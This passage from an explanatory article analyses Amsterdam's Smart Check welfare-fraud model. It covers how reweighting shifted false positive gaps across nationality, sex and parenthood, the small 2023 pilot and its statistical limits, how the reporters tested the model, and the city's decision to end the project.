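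On the earlier applications, the correction nearly equalised the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city claims in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, long after the pilot, and kept the claim.

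The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, a gap the city had not tried to correct. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the difference grew after reweighting. The city later said it had not checked for bias based on whether applicants had children. In the simulated medical classifier, reweighing shifted errors onto a small group that was part of the correction, but in Amsterdam some of the harm fell on a group the correction left out.

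The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened. When base rates differ, false positive rates, false discovery rates and flagging rates cannot all be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports overstates this constraint by saying that a smaller gap in false positive rates mathematically guarantees a larger gap in one or both of the other measures. A model that made no mistakes would have no gap in either error rate and a gap of only 13 points in flagging rates, compared with 18 for the first version. Reweighting is more likely to narrow one gap while widening another because it mainly changes who gets flagged, without adding information about who needs an investigation.

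### Which features changed is unknown

Neither the city's register entry nor the reporters' articles compare the features' contributions before and after reweighting, so it is unknown which features gained or lost importance.

Some feature weights must have changed, because Smart Check had no nationality column whose weight could change instead. The most likely are the weights of features that differ most between Western and non-Western applicants. As with district in the invented city, even a large fall in one of these weights would not show whether the feature had been only a proxy or a real sign of errors in an application.

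The comparison would be easy to make. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, and they used the model to score an invented applicant. Plotting the first version's 15 curves over the reweighted version's would show where they differ. Averaging the size of each feature's contribution over the same applicants would then rank the features in each version.

### The pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to the reporters. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26 per cent. An employee with a checklist then decided whether a flagged application needed an investigation, a second employee carried it out, and a third decided on benefits.

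This time the model more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly investigated more often.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted, earlier applications | Reweighted, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | non-Dutch | about equal | Dutch |
| Sex | women | men | men | women |
| Parenthood | not reported | parents | parents, by more | parents |

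Each cell shows which group had more people wrongly flagged. In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

The model was also supposed to flag fewer people and be right about more of them. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick applications that needed one. The city concluded in its own evaluation that the model selected such applications more effectively than the manual process did. The accounts also differ on whether a direct comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the manual process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model can only be compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

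### How the reporters checked the results

European privacy law prevented the city from handing over data on individual applicants, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports knew of no earlier arrangement like this. The totals covered the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. They showed the number of correct and wrong decisions by gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

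The method depends on trusting the city, although the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The city also could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

### Why the gaps may have reversed

On the earlier data, the reweighted model had no gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Reweighting alone therefore cannot have caused the reversals. Something must have differed between the earlier applications and the pilot, even if only by chance.

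One difference was the share of people who needed an investigation. The published error rates imply that this share was about half in the data behind the first table, much as in the training data, whereas caseworkers flagged 7 per cent of applicants in the pilot. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants risk scores that are too high. If the true shares were 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in the pilot, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of only about 9 per cent, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag people with a real risk of 56 per cent. This calculation is rough, since caseworkers' flags are not the same as real need, but it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that a higher one could have prevented many of the unnecessary investigations.

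But a lower base rate does not explain why Dutch applicants now fared worse. On the earlier data, equal false positive shares would have meant a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them needed no investigation. When hardly anyone in either group needs investigation, the false positive share is almost the same as the false positive rate. If nothing else had changed, the pilot should therefore have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but it wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants. The applicants may have differed in other ways, such as their assets or housing, since more than a year separated the two sets of applications.

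Noisy labels are another possible explanation. Experts judged whether flags were wrong in the first test, while regular staff with a checklist did so in the pilot. If staff found fault more readily with applications from migrants and men, they would count fewer of the flags in those groups as wrong. Women and Dutch nationals would then appear to be wrongly flagged more often, as they did in both the pilot and the caseworkers' figures. Nobody has published a test of this explanation, which would require several reviewers to judge the same applications without knowing the applicant's nationality or sex.

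The pilot was also small. Suppose the model was wrong about half of the 408 applications it flagged, and men and women applied in equal numbers. A difference of 22 per cent would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.94 to 1.57, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The result would be statistically significant only if more than three quarters of the flags had been wrong. Looking at eight groupings also makes it more likely that at least one gap arises by chance.

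Correcting for one attribute at a time does the least to explain the reversals, but it does help explain the wider gap for parents, which appeared before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials of a related problem in a letter. He argued that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The published totals cannot confirm this because they break the results down by only one characteristic at a time. Even with a finer breakdown, the 408 flagged applications would include too few errors in such small subgroups to compare.

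### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over, and later explained that a model with enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The official evaluation stated more cautiously that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. No pilot could have done that, so it would have been more useful to ask how large a gap the city would accept and how many applications it would need to detect one.

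Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was statistically reasonable. Under the same assumptions as before, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 22 per cent difference between men and women requires about 5,400 applications. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought in between 4,700 and 6,300. But those applicants would have faced real investigations while the city was finding out whether the model was fair.

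Many critics objected to more than the measured gaps. In March 2022, before the city had tested the first version, the Participation Council called for an end to the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, mentions only that the council gave "valuable input". De Zwart doubted that the city should ever use past data to judge what people will do. Others questioned the cost, which the city estimated at €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

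Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, raised the opposite concern. Ending the pilot returned the screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the reporters published their investigation.
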